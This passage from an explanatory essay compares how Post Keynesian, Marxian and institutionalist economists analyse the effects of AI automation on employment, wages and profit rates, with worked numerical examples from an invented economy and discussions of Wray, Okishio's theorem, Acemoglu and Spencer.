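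After this fall, output grows at the same rate as autonomous spending. According to Hein, a change in the profit share alters the level of output in these models but not its long-run growth rate. Employment also depends on productivity. If autonomous spending grows by 2% a year and output per worker by 3%, employment shrinks by about 1% a year. The models' weak point is the assumption that this spending is autonomous. Over decades, governments spend more when tax revenue rises, and banks lend more to households with higher incomes, so some of this spending may depend on how much the economy can produce.

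### Why cheaper labour may not bring jobs back

Displaced workers could offer to work for less, which creates jobs in neoclassical models. In the Post Keynesian run, a lower wage reduces employment if prices stay the same. If the wage falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the labour cost of a unit is 0.40, output falls to 44 ÷ 0.60 = 73, and employment falls from 68 people to 59.

*Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment* (Cesaratto, Serrano and Stirati, 2003) adds a more technical objection, from a dispute between economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The neoclassical argument treats capital as a quantity that firms can spread over more or fewer workers. But capital consists of different goods, such as looms, lorries and computers, which economists can add up only by their prices, and those prices depend on wages and interest rates. When the wage falls, the measured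 amount of capital changes even if the machines are the same, so economists can't assume that firms will switch to methods that use more labour.

In 1966 Paul Samuelson, a leading neoclassical economist, gave an example of two ways to make the same bottle of drink. Method A takes 7 workers two years before the bottle is ready. Method B takes 2 workers three years before and 6 more one year before. The price of the bottle has to cover the wages plus interest from the day the firm paid them.

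| Interest rate | Cost of A, in wages | Cost of B, in wages | Cheaper method | Workers it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 | A | 7 |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 | B | 8 |
| 150% | 43.8 | 46.3 | A | 7 |

A higher interest rate leaves less of the bottle's price for wages, so the wage falls from each row to the next. At first, firms respond as neoclassical theory predicts and switch to the method that uses more workers. When the wage falls further, they switch back to the method that uses fewer.

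Cesaratto and colleagues conclude that the critique "demolishes" the claim that markets restore full employment after technical change. They return to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's view that compensation mechanisms don't work automatically. The critique does show that firms may not use more labour when it becomes cheaper, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Samuelson's example requires interest rates far above normal, and economists who have searched industrial data for such reversals have found few.

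### Profits in an economy of robots

In the Levy Economics Institute working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Wray (2026) applies Kalecki's equation to forecasts that AI will do all work. The economist Joan Robinson had already asked what happens if robots make all consumer goods and also make the robots. Nobody would then earn a wage, so workers would buy nothing. Wray argues that profits would equal what the owners consume, and that any amount the owners tried to save would reduce profits by the same amount. For profits to grow, owners would have to borrow more every year to pay for their consumption. Wray calls this a strange form of capitalism, since capitalists want to end up with more money than they started with.

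The argument leaves out investment, which adds to profits in Kalecki's equation just as owners' consumption does. If one firm buys robots from another, the seller makes a profit even though it pays no wages. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, in which people invest more than half of output, is therefore consistent with the equation. The schools disagree about whether firms would keep buying robots with so few customers left.

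Wray also considers a basic income, which would give everyone enough to live on without working. If the government paid for it without raising taxes, its deficit would create an equal amount of profit. But Wray thinks money would then have little purpose, because a rule would divide the robots' output among the population.

For now, Wray sees AI mainly as a source of spending. He reports that the AI boom accounted for 40% of US growth in the first half of 2025, and that the economy outside the technology sector grew by only 0.1%. Figures like these can overstate the effect, because some of the spending goes to imported chips, and imports don't count towards GDP. Wray found little sign in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for labour.

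He expects the boom to end badly. Chip makers invest in the companies that buy their chips, and lenders accept the chips as security for loans, although newer chips may make them nearly worthless within a few years. Even a slowdown in investment, short of a crash, would be enough to hurt both banks and output. This would be more damaging than the boom and slump in the invented economy, because firms would also have debts they couldn't repay.

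Wray also thinks weak demand helps explain why the internet hardly shows up in productivity data. Statisticians measure productivity as the value of output per hour of work, so productivity can't grow quickly if spending doesn't. A Post Keynesian could explain small measured gains from AI in the same way, whereas Acemoglu would attribute them to the small number of tasks AI affects.

### A 2019 forecast for Europe

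Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, published one of the few large studies of automation based on a Post Keynesian model. The study, *Technology scenario* (Lewney, Alexandri and Storrie, 2019), uses E3ME, Cambridge Econometrics' macroeconometric model of the world economy.

Lewney and colleagues started with estimates of how many jobs machines could technically do. In European manufacturing, they included every job outside management, the professions and technical work. They assumed that automating one job cost about €103,000 in 2018, at 2005 prices, or 40% less in a low-cost case, and that this cost would fall by 5% a year. Automating every job that machines could do would have required an implausible amount of investment, so they scaled the numbers down to a limit they describe as arbitrary. Firms would still replace 12.6% of jobs in the high-cost case and 17.2%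 in the low-cost case. They entered these direct losses into the E3ME model as assumptions and used it to calculate the resulting effects.

| EU in 2030, compared with no faster automation | Work that machines take over directly | Jobs | GDP | Consumer spending | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 12.6% | −10.0% | +6.6% | −5.3% | +39.9% |
| Low cost | 17.2% | −16.0% | +4.4% | −6.7% | +34.7% |
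| Low cost, shorter hours | 17.2% | −10.9% | +5.9% | −4.6% | +33.5% |

The baseline had 243 million jobs in 2030, so the losses come to about 24 million and 39 million. GDP rises because firms spend heavily on machines, even though households lose wages and consume less. As in the invented economy, expensive machines are better for output and jobs than cheap ones. But in E3ME the final job losses are smaller than the direct ones, because investment rises by more than a third.

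In the third case, laws everywhere cut working hours by 5% without cutting pay. This saves about 12 million jobs compared with the low-cost case, mostly because the same work needs about 5% more people when each works 5% fewer hours. Higher consumer spending accounts for the rest.

Lewney and colleagues call their scenario exercise highly speculative. Nobody can check the job losses directly, even in 2030, because they are differences from a hypothetical Europe without faster automation. The baseline also dates from 2017, before the pandemic, and includes the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU.

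The study's assumptions about which jobs are at risk are outdated. It treated professional work in manufacturing as safe, and all three scenarios have more computing professionals in 2030 than in 2018. The largest proportional losses are in manufacturing and utilities. AI has since become good at writing, programming and analysis, and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 has office and professional workers losing their jobs while construction wages rise. The study's mechanism, in which lost wages reduce consumption while investment raises output, doesn't depend on whose jobs disappear. But the equations come from past data, and E3ME's *Our approach* acknowledges that results become less certain when the economy's structure changes over a long period.

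### Falling prices, central banks and owners who spend

Neoclassical economists can object that the invented economy does badly because its prices never fall. Labour costs fall by a fifth, but firms charge the same, so their mark-up on labour costs rises from 67% to 108%. In Blecker's own model, the profit share depends only on the mark-up. If competition held the mark-up at 67%, prices would fall by a fifth and each wage would buy 25% more. Output would be 110 and 88 people would have jobs if owners and firms still bought the same quantity of goods. If they spent the same amount of money instead, their 44 would buy goods that used to cost 55. Full employment would then need purchases of only 50 at the old prices, so everyone could go back to work.

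Post Keynesians reply that a few large firms dominate many industries and don't cut prices when their costs fall. Hein attributes this argument to the economist Josef Steindl, who held that labour-saving technology raises mark-ups in such industries. If machines get cheaper, firms may also spend less on them. When prices and wages fall, debts become harder to repay. In the Eurofound scenarios, consumer prices fell by between 1.9% and 4.8%, which wasn't enough to make up for the lost wages. The objection is still the strongest of the three, because whether firms pass on their savings from AI depends on how much they compete, and that will differ between industries.

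A central bank could also cut interest rates when spending falls, and New Keynesian models rely on this response. Post Keynesians argue that long-term interest rates have little effect on investment, since a firm with idle machines has no reason to borrow to buy more. They trust government spending more. In the invented economy, a deficit of 21 would restore full employment and raise profits from 44 to 65. Kalecki argued in 1943 that business leaders would resist such a policy even though it would increase their profits, because workers who can easily find another job are harder to control.

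AI could lead owners to spend more, but their spending would have to rise before their profits did, because the owners in the invented economy, taken together, have no extra profit left after paying for the AI system. That can happen if share prices rise or banks lend freely, and an investment boom could supply the missing 21 by itself. Post Keynesians accept this, but say that nothing guarantees the spending will arrive or last.

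Post Keynesians have a harder time explaining why spending has kept up with what machines can produce for two centuries. For the decades after the Second World War, Steindl pointed to higher public spending, technological competition between East and West, growing trade, and Europe's chance to catch up with the United States. Each probably helped, but if nothing connects spending to what an economy can produce, it is surprising that the two have stayed so close for so long.

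## The Marxian view: profit comes from labour

Kalecki explained profits by what owners and firms spend, while Marx looked for their source in production, before firms sell anything. In his labour theory of value, a good is worth the amount of labour normally needed to make it, including the labour that went into the machines and materials used up. A machine passes its value on to its products as it wears out, but adds nothing further. Workers add more value than they receive in wages, and the owners keep the difference.

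A worker in the invented economy adds a value of 1 a year and earns 0.6, so in a five-day week she works three days for herself and two for the owners. Marx's terms for these amounts are:

| Term | Meaning | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Constant capital (c) | Money that firms have put into machines and materials | 140 |
| Variable capital (v) | Wages | 60 |
| Surplus value (s) | Value that workers add beyond their wages | 40 |

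The rate of profit is s/(c + v), which here is 40/200, or 20%. Marx counts wages as capital because firms usually pay workers before they sell what the workers make. The neoclassical run left wages out of capital, so its return was 28.6%. The rate of exploitation is s/v, or 67%. The organic composition of capital, c/v, is spending on machines and materials divided by spending on wages, or 2.3.

In *Capital Vol. III*, published posthumously in 1894, Marx argued that the rate of profit tends to fall as firms mechanise. In his example, wages and surplus value stay at 100 each while constant capital rises from 50 to 400, so the rate of profit falls from 67% to 20% even though owners exploit each worker as much as before.

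### Why each firm automates

Firms buy machines because the first to do so gains. Suppose one firm in the invented economy employs 10 workers and owns machines and materials worth 14. For 2, it can buy an AI system that does the work of two people. To keep the sums short, suppose the system never wears out. (The wear of 4 a year for the whole economy would change the rates below by less than two percentage points.)

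| | Workers | Capital, including wages | Price of a unit | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 20% |
| First firm to buy AI | 8 | 20.8 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 25% |
| Last firm without AI | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 10% |
| All firms have AI | 8 | 20.8 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 15.4% |

The first firm to buy the system saves wages and still sells at the old price. Its competitors then buy the same system and undercut one another until the price of a unit falls to 0.80, the labour it now takes. A firm that refuses to buy the system earns only 10%, so they all buy it and end up with less than the 20% they started with. Marx wrote that no capitalist voluntarily adopts a method that lowers the rate of profit, but that competition makes the rate fall anyway.

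### The rate of profit in the whole economy

In the table above, a worker's wage stays at 0.6, so it buys 25% more when the price falls by a fifth. Real wages therefore rise as fast as output per worker. But if the 20 people who lost their jobs compete for work, firms may be able to cut wages as prices fall, so that a wage buys no more than before.

| | Before | Wages keep pace with productivity | Real wage stays the same |
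|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Labour value of each wage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Goods each wage buys | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Constant capital | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| Variable capital | 60 | 48 | 38.4 |
| Surplus value | 40 | 32 | 41.6 |
| Rate of profit | 20% | 15.4% | 21% |

The rate of profit stays at 20% if the labour value of each wage is 0.50. That wage buys 0.625 units of goods, 4% more than before, while output per worker has risen by 25%. So the rate falls if real wages rise by more than about a sixth as much as output per worker.

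Total profits can grow while the rate of profit falls. Suppose wages keep pace and firms go on investing until all 100 people work with AI. Constant capital is then 200 and surplus value is 40 again, but the rate is still 15.4%. With 125 workers, surplus value would be 50. Marx thought this was normal under capitalism, because owners keep adding to their capital and hiring more people to work with it.

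### What slows the fall

Marx called his law a tendency because other forces work against it, and he lists them in the next chapter of *Capital Vol. III*. Firms can lengthen the working day, speed up the work, or pay less than workers need to live on. Foreign trade can bring in cheaper food and materials.

Higher productivity also makes machines cheaper. The run above valued them at the price firms paid. If they too become a fifth cheaper, constant capital falls from 160 to 128. The rate of profit is then 18.2% if wages keep pace with productivity, and 25% if the real wage stays the same. Cheaper machines reduce the fall in the rate of profit in the first case but do not prevent it.

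Marx thought that more exploitation could only delay the fall in the profit rate, since a firm can't take more from its workers than the value they add. If AI left 20 workers in the invented economy, surplus value could not exceed 20 even if they worked for nothing, so with constant capital of 220 the profit rate could not exceed 9%. But this limit also depends on the price of machines. If 20 people can make what 100 used to, goods take a fifth as much labour to make. If the machines' value fell by the same proportion, they would be worth 44, and the limit would be 45%.

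### The reserve army and crises

Marx called the unemployed the industrial reserve army. Their competition for jobs holds down the wages of employed workers, which helps determine whether the rate of profit in the invented economy is 15.4% or 21%.

Cheap labour also slows automation. Suppose an AI system cost 15 a year to run and did the work of 20 people. It would replace labour that creates 20 in value, but firms would save only 12 in wages, so none would buy it. *Capital Vol. III* describes a machine that halves the labour in a product but triples the cost of wear. The firm's total costs stay the same, so it keeps the old equipment.

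In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu (2025) says this is why Marx did not expect automation to cause lasting mass unemployment under capitalism. As long as displaced people will work for little, some firm will find it profitable to hire them. Liu contrasts this with Ricardo, who thought machines could leave workers permanently without jobs. But Marx thought the new jobs would mostly go to people who came after the displaced workers.

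When the rate of profit falls, owners look for better returns in speculation and untested ventures, some of which fail. Marx described the crises that follow as "momentary and forcible solutions". Bankrupt firms sell their machines cheaply, unemployment pushes wages down, and the surviving firms become profitable again. In the invented economy, with wages keeping pace, the rate would rise from 15.4% back to 20% if a crisis cut the value of constant capital from 160 to 112.

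### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio published what became the main objection to Marx's law. Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, gives a short proof. Suppose real wages do not change and prices settle where every industry earns the same rate of profit. If a new method raises a single firm's profit at current prices, the general rate of profit will be higher once all firms use the method and prices have adjusted. The one exception is a method for making luxuries that neither workers nor industry use, which leaves the general rate unchanged.

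Bowles's proof starts with a hypothetical version of the new method, just wasteful enough to be only as profitable as the old one. In the invented economy, this would be an AI system that cost 72 instead of 20. Firms would produce 100, pay wages of 48 and keep 52. On capital of 260, the rate of profit would still be 20%. The actual system does the same work for less money, so firms need less of one input and no more of any other, and the rate of profit has to be higher. It is 52 on capital of 208, or 25%, which is also what the first firm earned.

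The proof assumes that land is not scarce, all labour is alike, and firms use up their machines within one production period. Bowles adds that the theorem holds only while real wages stay the same, so it doesn't disprove Marx's tendency.

### Marxian replies to Okishio

Marxists most often reply that real wages do rise. Basu (2024), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Profit*, points out that Marx and Okishio can both be right, because Marx assumed a constant wage share and Okishio a constant real wage. The rate of profit falls if wages grow faster than a threshold between these two cases. In the invented economy, with machines valued at what firms paid, wages reach this threshold when their labour value is 0.50. Basu and Orellana's *Marx after Okishio* (2022) derives conditions under which a method that cuts firms' costs lowers the rate of profit while the rate of exploitation stays constant.

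Basu then asks when wages would rise that fast, and compares three closures:

- In a poor country with many underemployed farmers, firms can hire at a constant real wage.
- In a rich country with strong labour, wages keep pace with productivity, as they roughly did until the end of the 1970s.
- In a rich country with weak labour, wages adjust until the demand for workers grows as fast as the supply, and unemployment stays constant.

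With strong labour, any profitable method that saves labour but needs more capital per unit of output lowers the rate of profit. In the other two cases, the rate can fall only if firms adopt the method because they expect wages to drop. Suppose the AI system cost 80. At the present wage of 0.6, firms would earn 19.4% with it and would not buy it. If they expect layoffs to push the wage down to 0.5, they expect to earn 23% and buy it. If the wage then stays at 0.6, they earn only 19.4%.

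AI is therefore most likely to lower the rate of profit where workers are strong enough to share the gains. Marx called it absurd to explain a falling rate of profit by rising wages, but in his arithmetic a constant rate of exploitation means that real wages rise with productivity.

A smaller group, often called temporalists, objects to how Okishio measures capital. They argue that firms must earn a return on what they paid for their machines, whatever the machines would cost today. *Two Concepts of Value, Two Rates of Profit, Two Laws of Motion* gives an example. A firm that ends the year with 10% more goods than it started with makes 18.8% on its money if prices rise by 8%. If it ends with 12% more goods but prices rise by only 2%, it makes 14.2%.

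The same thing would happen in the invented economy if the AI system cost 40. With the real wage fixed, the first firm to buy it would earn 22.8%, but after prices had fallen by a fifth, all firms would earn only 19% on the money they had put in. *The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary* argues that such cases satisfy all of Okishio's premises but contradict his conclusion. Freeman's *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* offers a general proof. The economist Duncan Foley replied that these examples work only because the amount of money representing an hour of labour changes, which the temporalists deny.

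Even if the temporalists are right about this, the loss falls on firms that bought before prices dropped. When they replace their machines at the new prices, the rate returns to 22.8%. It stays low only if new rounds of automation keep making recent purchases obsolete. That could happen with AI, given Wray's warning that chips may lose most of their value within a few years.

Links' *The declining rate of profit* makes a weaker reply. It accuses Okishio of assuming that machines always get cheap enough to offset their growing number. But if real wages stay the same, this follows from firms refusing to buy unprofitable machines, so Okishio does not need to assume it.

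### Profits when machines do everything

If profit comes only from labour, an economy without workers has no profit. The economist Branko Milanovic starts from this conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin republished in 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. Since most people expect AI to raise profits, he asks whether Marx was wrong, and answers that a labour-intensive sector could keep profits up.

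Suppose that one sector has machines worth 100 and employs nobody. The other has machines worth 40, pays wages of 60 and produces surplus value of 40. Investors move their money wherever it earns more, so prices adjust until both sectors earn the same rate, 40/200, or 20%. Each sector has capital of 100, so each makes a profit of 20, although workers in the second sector produced all the surplus value. If the labour-intensive sector shrank by half, the rate would fall to 13.3% in both sectors.

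Milanovic expects the labour-intensive sector to grow, because people will pay more for human nurses, cooks, athletes and excellent teachers when machines do everything else. Marx similarly thought that displaced workers would supply cheap labour to new industries, especially luxury ones, and that these industries would raise the average rate of profit. But he expected them to pay low wages and to mechanise in time. Milanovic expects some workers in the labour-intensive sector to be more skilled than today's. One reader of his essay doubted that the taste for human work would last, since people who grow up with AI-made music and writing may not miss the human kind.

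Milanovic adds that neoclassical economists should also expect profits to vanish under full automation, because workers without wages could not buy the products. This argument is closer to a Post Keynesian one, but even in Kalecki's equation owners make a profit as long as they consume or invest.

### What depends on the labour theory of value

The claim that full automation abolishes profit depends on the labour theory of value. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, machines worth 100 leave their owners 40 a year after wear, which they can consume or turn into more machines. Most economists would call this profit. In Marx's terms, it is wealth but not surplus value, because nobody worked. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends Marx's position and describes the idea that technology itself creates profit as an illusion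 that capitalists share. But owners who can live on the 40 have little reason to care whether it counts as surplus value.

The falling rate of profit does not depend on the labour theory of value. If output stays at 100, wages take 60% of it, and firms need machines worth 160 instead of 140, the return on machines falls from 28.6% to 25%. Basu derives his results from output, wages and capital alone. The first firm's advantage, the pressure that unemployed people put on wages, and the recovery of profits after bankruptcies also make sense without labour values.

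### A growth model with automation capital

*Automation Capital, Income Distribution and Growth with Institutional Wage-Setting*, a working paper by Zamparelli (2026) from the New School for Social Research, presents a model in which profits continue under full automation. Ordinary machines need either a worker or "automation capital" to operate them. As in much Marxian work, institutions such as unions set the real wage, and the supply of labour adjusts. Owners save part of their profits and divide their investment between the two kinds of capital.

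Zamparelli finds a threshold for the share of investment that goes into automation. In the invented economy, each job needs ordinary machines worth 1.4, and an AI system that takes over the job costs 1, so creating a job and automating it costs 2.4. If firms put less than 1/2.4, or 42%, of their investment into AI, people get some of the new jobs and the labour share settles at a stable level, which is lower the more firms automate. If firms put in more than 42%, AI takes all the new jobs and then the old ones, until wages make up none of the national income.

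Whether automation speeds up growth depends on the wage, because owners invest out of profits.

| Wage | Return if a person does the job | Return if AI does the job | Effect of automation on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4/1.4 = 28.6% | 1/2.4 = 41.7% | Faster |
| 0.4 | 0.6/1.4 = 42.9% | 1/2.4 = 41.7% | Slower |

When wages are low, AI requires a lot of capital and saves little on labour. Owners who look far ahead therefore automate everything if wages are high and nothing if they are low. Owners with a shorter horizon may automate some jobs even at low wages, because they gain a larger share of income now and care less about slower growth later.

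In this model, a union that wants both good wages and more jobs will accept a low wage to keep firms from automating everything. In the invented economy, the wage would have to stay below 0.42. If the price of AI fell by half, the limit would drop to 0.26. Accepting low wages is therefore a poor defence for workers if AI keeps getting cheaper.

### Marxists on the AI boom

Marxists disagree about what AI will do to capitalism, including how much the falling rate of profit matters. Michael Roberts (2026), in *Just one big trade*, thinks that if AI succeeds for capital, it will be at workers' expense, as in the run where the rate of profit rises to 21%. He defends Marx's law and bases his explanation of crises on it, although his *Global profits* reports that profits have grown faster in the 2020s because the labour share is falling. Roberts's *David Harvey and the ever-changing contours of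 capitalism* reports that Harvey, a geographer, rejects any single cause of crises. For Harvey, a fall in the rate of profit is at most one of several causes.

Timcke (2026) interprets the AI boom as a result of low profitability. On this view, owners are putting capital into AI because they have more than they can invest profitably elsewhere, and the boom is not evidence that AI has made the economy more productive.

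Cosmonaut's *The Capitalist in the 21st Century* (2026) attributes the falling rate of profit to investment rather than to the replacement of workers. If owners invest a fifth of their profits and earn 20%, their capital grows by 4% a year. If they invest two-fifths and the economy still grows by 4%, the rate of profit has to fall to 10%. The essay predicts that this will shrink the capitalist class, because owners have less of the profit left to live on, and that it will give the state more control over investment. A country that invested heavily in AI for many years could see these effects even if AI replaced no workers.

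## The institutionalist view: rules and power decide the outcome

In the Marxian calculations, the rate of profit depended on whether workers could win higher wages as productivity rose. Institutionalist economists study what strengthens or weakens workers' bargaining power, such as labour law, union contracts and custom. They expect the same AI system to have different effects in countries with different rules.

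A forecast that begins with firms dismissing 20 people in the invented economy assumes that firms are allowed to dismiss people when a machine can do their work, that they needn't consult the staff before buying the machine, and that the owners keep the savings. A legislature could change any of these rules. Institutionalists also think that rules and power influence which kinds of AI companies build and how fast firms adopt them. If institutionalists are right, a model that holds the rules fixed leaves out the main cause of the outcome.

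### Old and new institutionalism

Two groups of economists are called institutionalists. The Association for Evolutionary Economics (AFEE) represents the older group. It traces its ideas to Veblen, Commons and Wesley Mitchell, and describes economies as "evolving, socially constructed and politically governed systems".

The newer group follows Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist. A bakery could hire a different baker every morning, but each time it would have to find one, agree on a price and check the work. Economists call the costs of making such deals transaction costs, and a permanent job avoids many of them. Oliver Williamson and Douglass North built on this idea. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) applies the idea to AI, which can change how much work a firm does itself and how much it buys from others. If AI agents can find a bookkeeper, agree on terms and check the accounts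 for almost nothing, a small firm has less reason to employ one.

New institutionalists mostly start from a market between people who know what they want, and ask when some other arrangement would be cheaper. The older institutionalists hold that a market can't exist until someone has made its rules. Commons studied how courts decide what counts as property and which contracts are binding. Until courts settle whether employees may strike, for instance, employers don't know what they are buying when they hire someone.

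The two groups also treat power differently. Suppose an employer can dismiss one worker today but must give another three months' notice. The second worker can hold out longer in an argument about pay. A new institutionalist would usually ask what costs the notice period saves, perhaps by encouraging workers to learn skills that only this firm needs. An older institutionalist would ask who fought for the rule and who loses by it. The two groups overlap, though, since North also wrote that people with bargaining power make rules to suit themselves.

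### Ayres and the habits that hold technology back

Clarence Ayres, who developed Veblen's ideas in the mid-twentieth century, divided human behaviour into two kinds. Technological behaviour means using tools and knowledge, and people judge it by whether it works. Ceremonial behaviour follows rank and tradition, and people justify it by pointing to authority or custom. Ayres thought technology keeps growing because people combine old tools into new ones, and that ceremonial habits slow this growth.

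Suppose a hospital's AI system reads X-rays as accurately as its radiologists, but the hospital requires a senior doctor to read every image again. Ayres would call the rule technological if the second reading catches mistakes, and ceremonial if it only protects the senior doctors' standing. An economist could test this by comparing patients with and without the second reading, though many rules are partly technological and partly ceremonial.

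Paul Dale Bush, a later institutionalist, argued that people in power tend to allow a new technology only as far as it leaves their position intact. He called a change progressive when habits that solve problems replace habits that protect status.

Supic and Josifidis (2025), in *Will Generative AI Bring Change*, apply these ideas to the United States and identify as original institutionalists, as the older school now calls itself. They take the idea of abundance from Ayres, Veblen and Commons. If machines can make enough for everybody, people are poor because of how society distributes income, and producing more won't fix that. In their view, large corporations now control technological change and stand in the way of reform.

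Supic and Josifidis expect the reform to come from well-paid professionals. Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, but generative AI affects analysts, lawyers and programmers. Jobs like these, which require judgement and follow no fixed routine, have grown from about 30% of US employment in the 1980s to 43% in the 2020s. Supic and Josifidis think most of these workers will keep their jobs but their pay will stagnate. Because these professionals are numerous, educated and influential, they could win a universal basic income, taxes on robots or shorter hours.

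That is possible, but many high earners also own shares in companies that gain from AI, so they may not want more redistribution. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that public opinion is unsettled, with many people afraid for their own jobs but a majority optimistic about AI overall. Institutionalists are unsure too. For the April 2026 issue of AFEE's journal, RePEc, a database of economics publications, lists an article by Supic and Josifidis on whether to expect progressive change and another by Avraham Baranes on why it may fail.

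### Choosing the direction of AI

Ayres thought technology would benefit people if habits stopped blocking it, whereas Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think technology itself can develop in the wrong direction. Many economists assume that higher productivity leads firms to hire more people and so raises wages. In a lecture on the book he wrote with Johnson, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu argues that this happens only if the technology makes workers more productive and the country has suitable institutions.

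Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can follow, so airlines stop paying for mechanics' training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it helps beginners most, so experienced mechanics may face more competition. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with few experts, so it creates skilled work without taking any away.

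Firms may choose tools that replace workers even when this makes the economy poorer. Suppose the 20 workers in the invented economy have bargained their pay up to 0.6 each a year, but would produce and earn only 0.4 in any other job. An AI system that costs 10 a year can do their work, so firms buy it to save 12 in wages. The workers find other jobs, where they produce 8. The economy has gained 8 and spent 10, so it is 2 poorer. Firms are 2 better off and the workers are 4 worse off.

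Economists call the extra 0.2 that each worker earned a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. They also attribute the emphasis on automation to conflict with unions, AI companies whose business is selling automation, and AI researchers' belief that machines should surpass people at everything. But they concede that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI development goes into automation, so their claim that the market neglects other uses rests partly on anecdote.

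They also argue that AI will often work better as an assistant than as a replacement, because it makes too many mistakes to work alone. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

The same technology can help or control workers. One app guides cleaners through their tasks, suggests products for difficult stains and checks the result. Amazon uses another to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology behind the two apps differs little, and say they can't predict which use will prevail.

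The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that he can't tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is. The second tool for mechanics shows the difficulty, since it helps some workers at the expense of others. A government that wanted to subsidise pro-worker AI would have to decide which workers to help.

Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) formally models how power and beliefs shape technology. Developers choose how much their technology relies on machines instead of workers. They rely more on machines when subsidies lower the cost of doing so, and a shared belief among researchers that machine-heavy technology is the future has the same effect. For example, if a subsidy cuts the cost by 20% and the belief acts like a further cut of 25%, the effective cost falls to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of its normal level.

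The lecture also explains why powerful people sometimes block useful technology. Suppose a ruling group receives 10 a year. A new technology would raise this to 12, but with an even chance that the group loses power after the first year and receives only 4 a year from then on. Its expected income after the first year is 8 a year. The group accepts the technology if it cares mainly about this year and refuses it if it looks far ahead.

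Acemoglu's model still has competitive markets for labour and capital, so he studies institutions with neoclassical tools. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes his work as institutional economics, but he doesn't call himself an institutionalist in the lecture, and he, Autor and Johnson don't use the label for themselves in their joint paper.

### Spencer on the value of work

Spencer (2026) argues in *Rethinking the economics of AI* that Acemoglu and Johnson do not go far enough. He calls his own approach political economy, meaning unorthodox economics combined with other social sciences.

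Spencer's main complaint is about how economists value work. In the standard neoclassical account, an hour of work is an hour of lost leisure, whatever the person does in it, so someone who lost a job but kept the pay would be better off. Yet studies consistently find that unemployment makes people unhappy for reasons beyond the lost income. Many economists, including Acemoglu and Johnson, now accept this and want to protect work. Spencer thinks they have gone too far the other way, because some work, such as closely monitored warehouse and delivery jobs, harms people.

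Spencer wants AI to take over the drudgery, leave people the work they value and shorten everyone's working hours. Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by 2030. Spencer faults Acemoglu and Johnson for saying nothing about working less. His argument implies that forecasts should measure what kind of work people do, as well as output and employment. Two economies can have the same output and employment even if AI does the dull tasks in one and does the interesting tasks in the other while people check its work.

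Spencer also objects that Acemoglu and Johnson ignore older writers on technology and power, such as Harry Braverman and Stephen Marglin, who argued in 1974 that employers use machines to control workers. He doubts that subsidies and taxes can redirect technology while private owners control it, and prefers worker ownership. As a first step, he points to Germany, where the law gives employees a say in company decisions. He says this system has combined better jobs with shorter hours as technology changed, but he doesn't compare the firms in it with similar firms outside it. A worker-owned firm would also still have to respond if rivals used AI to cut their prices.

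### How fast AI spreads

Veblen wrote in 1915 that British railways still used small freight wagons because the tracks and sidings suited them. Larger wagons would have been more efficient, but the railways would have had to rebuild much of the system to use them.

People outside the school make a similar argument about AI. Tawil describes a group he calls "the patient", which includes Acemoglu and the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change work over several decades, because it makes mistakes and firms take a long time to reorganise. Starting to use a tool takes less time than reorganising work around it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US patent office began adding AI to its search software in 2021, and that almost 80% of its examiners had used it by June 2024. The examiners still assess the applications.

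How fast AI takes over jobs also determines who loses. Suppose people in the invented economy work for 40 years, so that 2.5 of the 100 retire each year. If AI takes over 20 jobs in one year, firms dismiss most of the 20 workers. If it takes over 2 jobs a year for ten years, firms can leave retired workers' jobs unfilled and dismiss nobody, but they would then hire one young person every two years instead of five. In *Following the Light of the Sun*, published in AFEE's journal, Wigger (2025) asks how future managers will gain experience if entry-level jobs disappear.

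Workers can slow adoption too. Hollywood's screenwriters accepted word processors, but they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

Wigger writes that institutions took centuries to adjust fully to the first Industrial Revolution, that similar changes now take less than a decade, and that AI has caused disruption within months. He thinks people can still influence whether the result is good or bad. Old habits protect jobs only while the firms that keep them stay in business, and Tawil reports fears that new firms built around AI will speed up layoffs. Licensing laws and industry-wide contracts slow adoption more reliably because they also bind new firms. An AI system that could join a firm like a remote employee would also require less reorganisation than earlier machines did.

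### The invented economy with a shorter working week

Suppose a new law cuts the working week from 40 hours to 32 and forbids firms to reduce weekly pay. With the AI system, 80 people working 40 hours can produce 100 units. So can 100 people working 32 hours, and nobody loses a job.

Now suppose there is no such law and workers have no bargaining power, so firms dismiss 20 people. To isolate the effect of the rule, assume owners spend enough to keep output at 100, unlike in the Post Keynesian run.

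| | Before AI | Shorter hours | No bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Hours a week | 40 | 32 | 40 |
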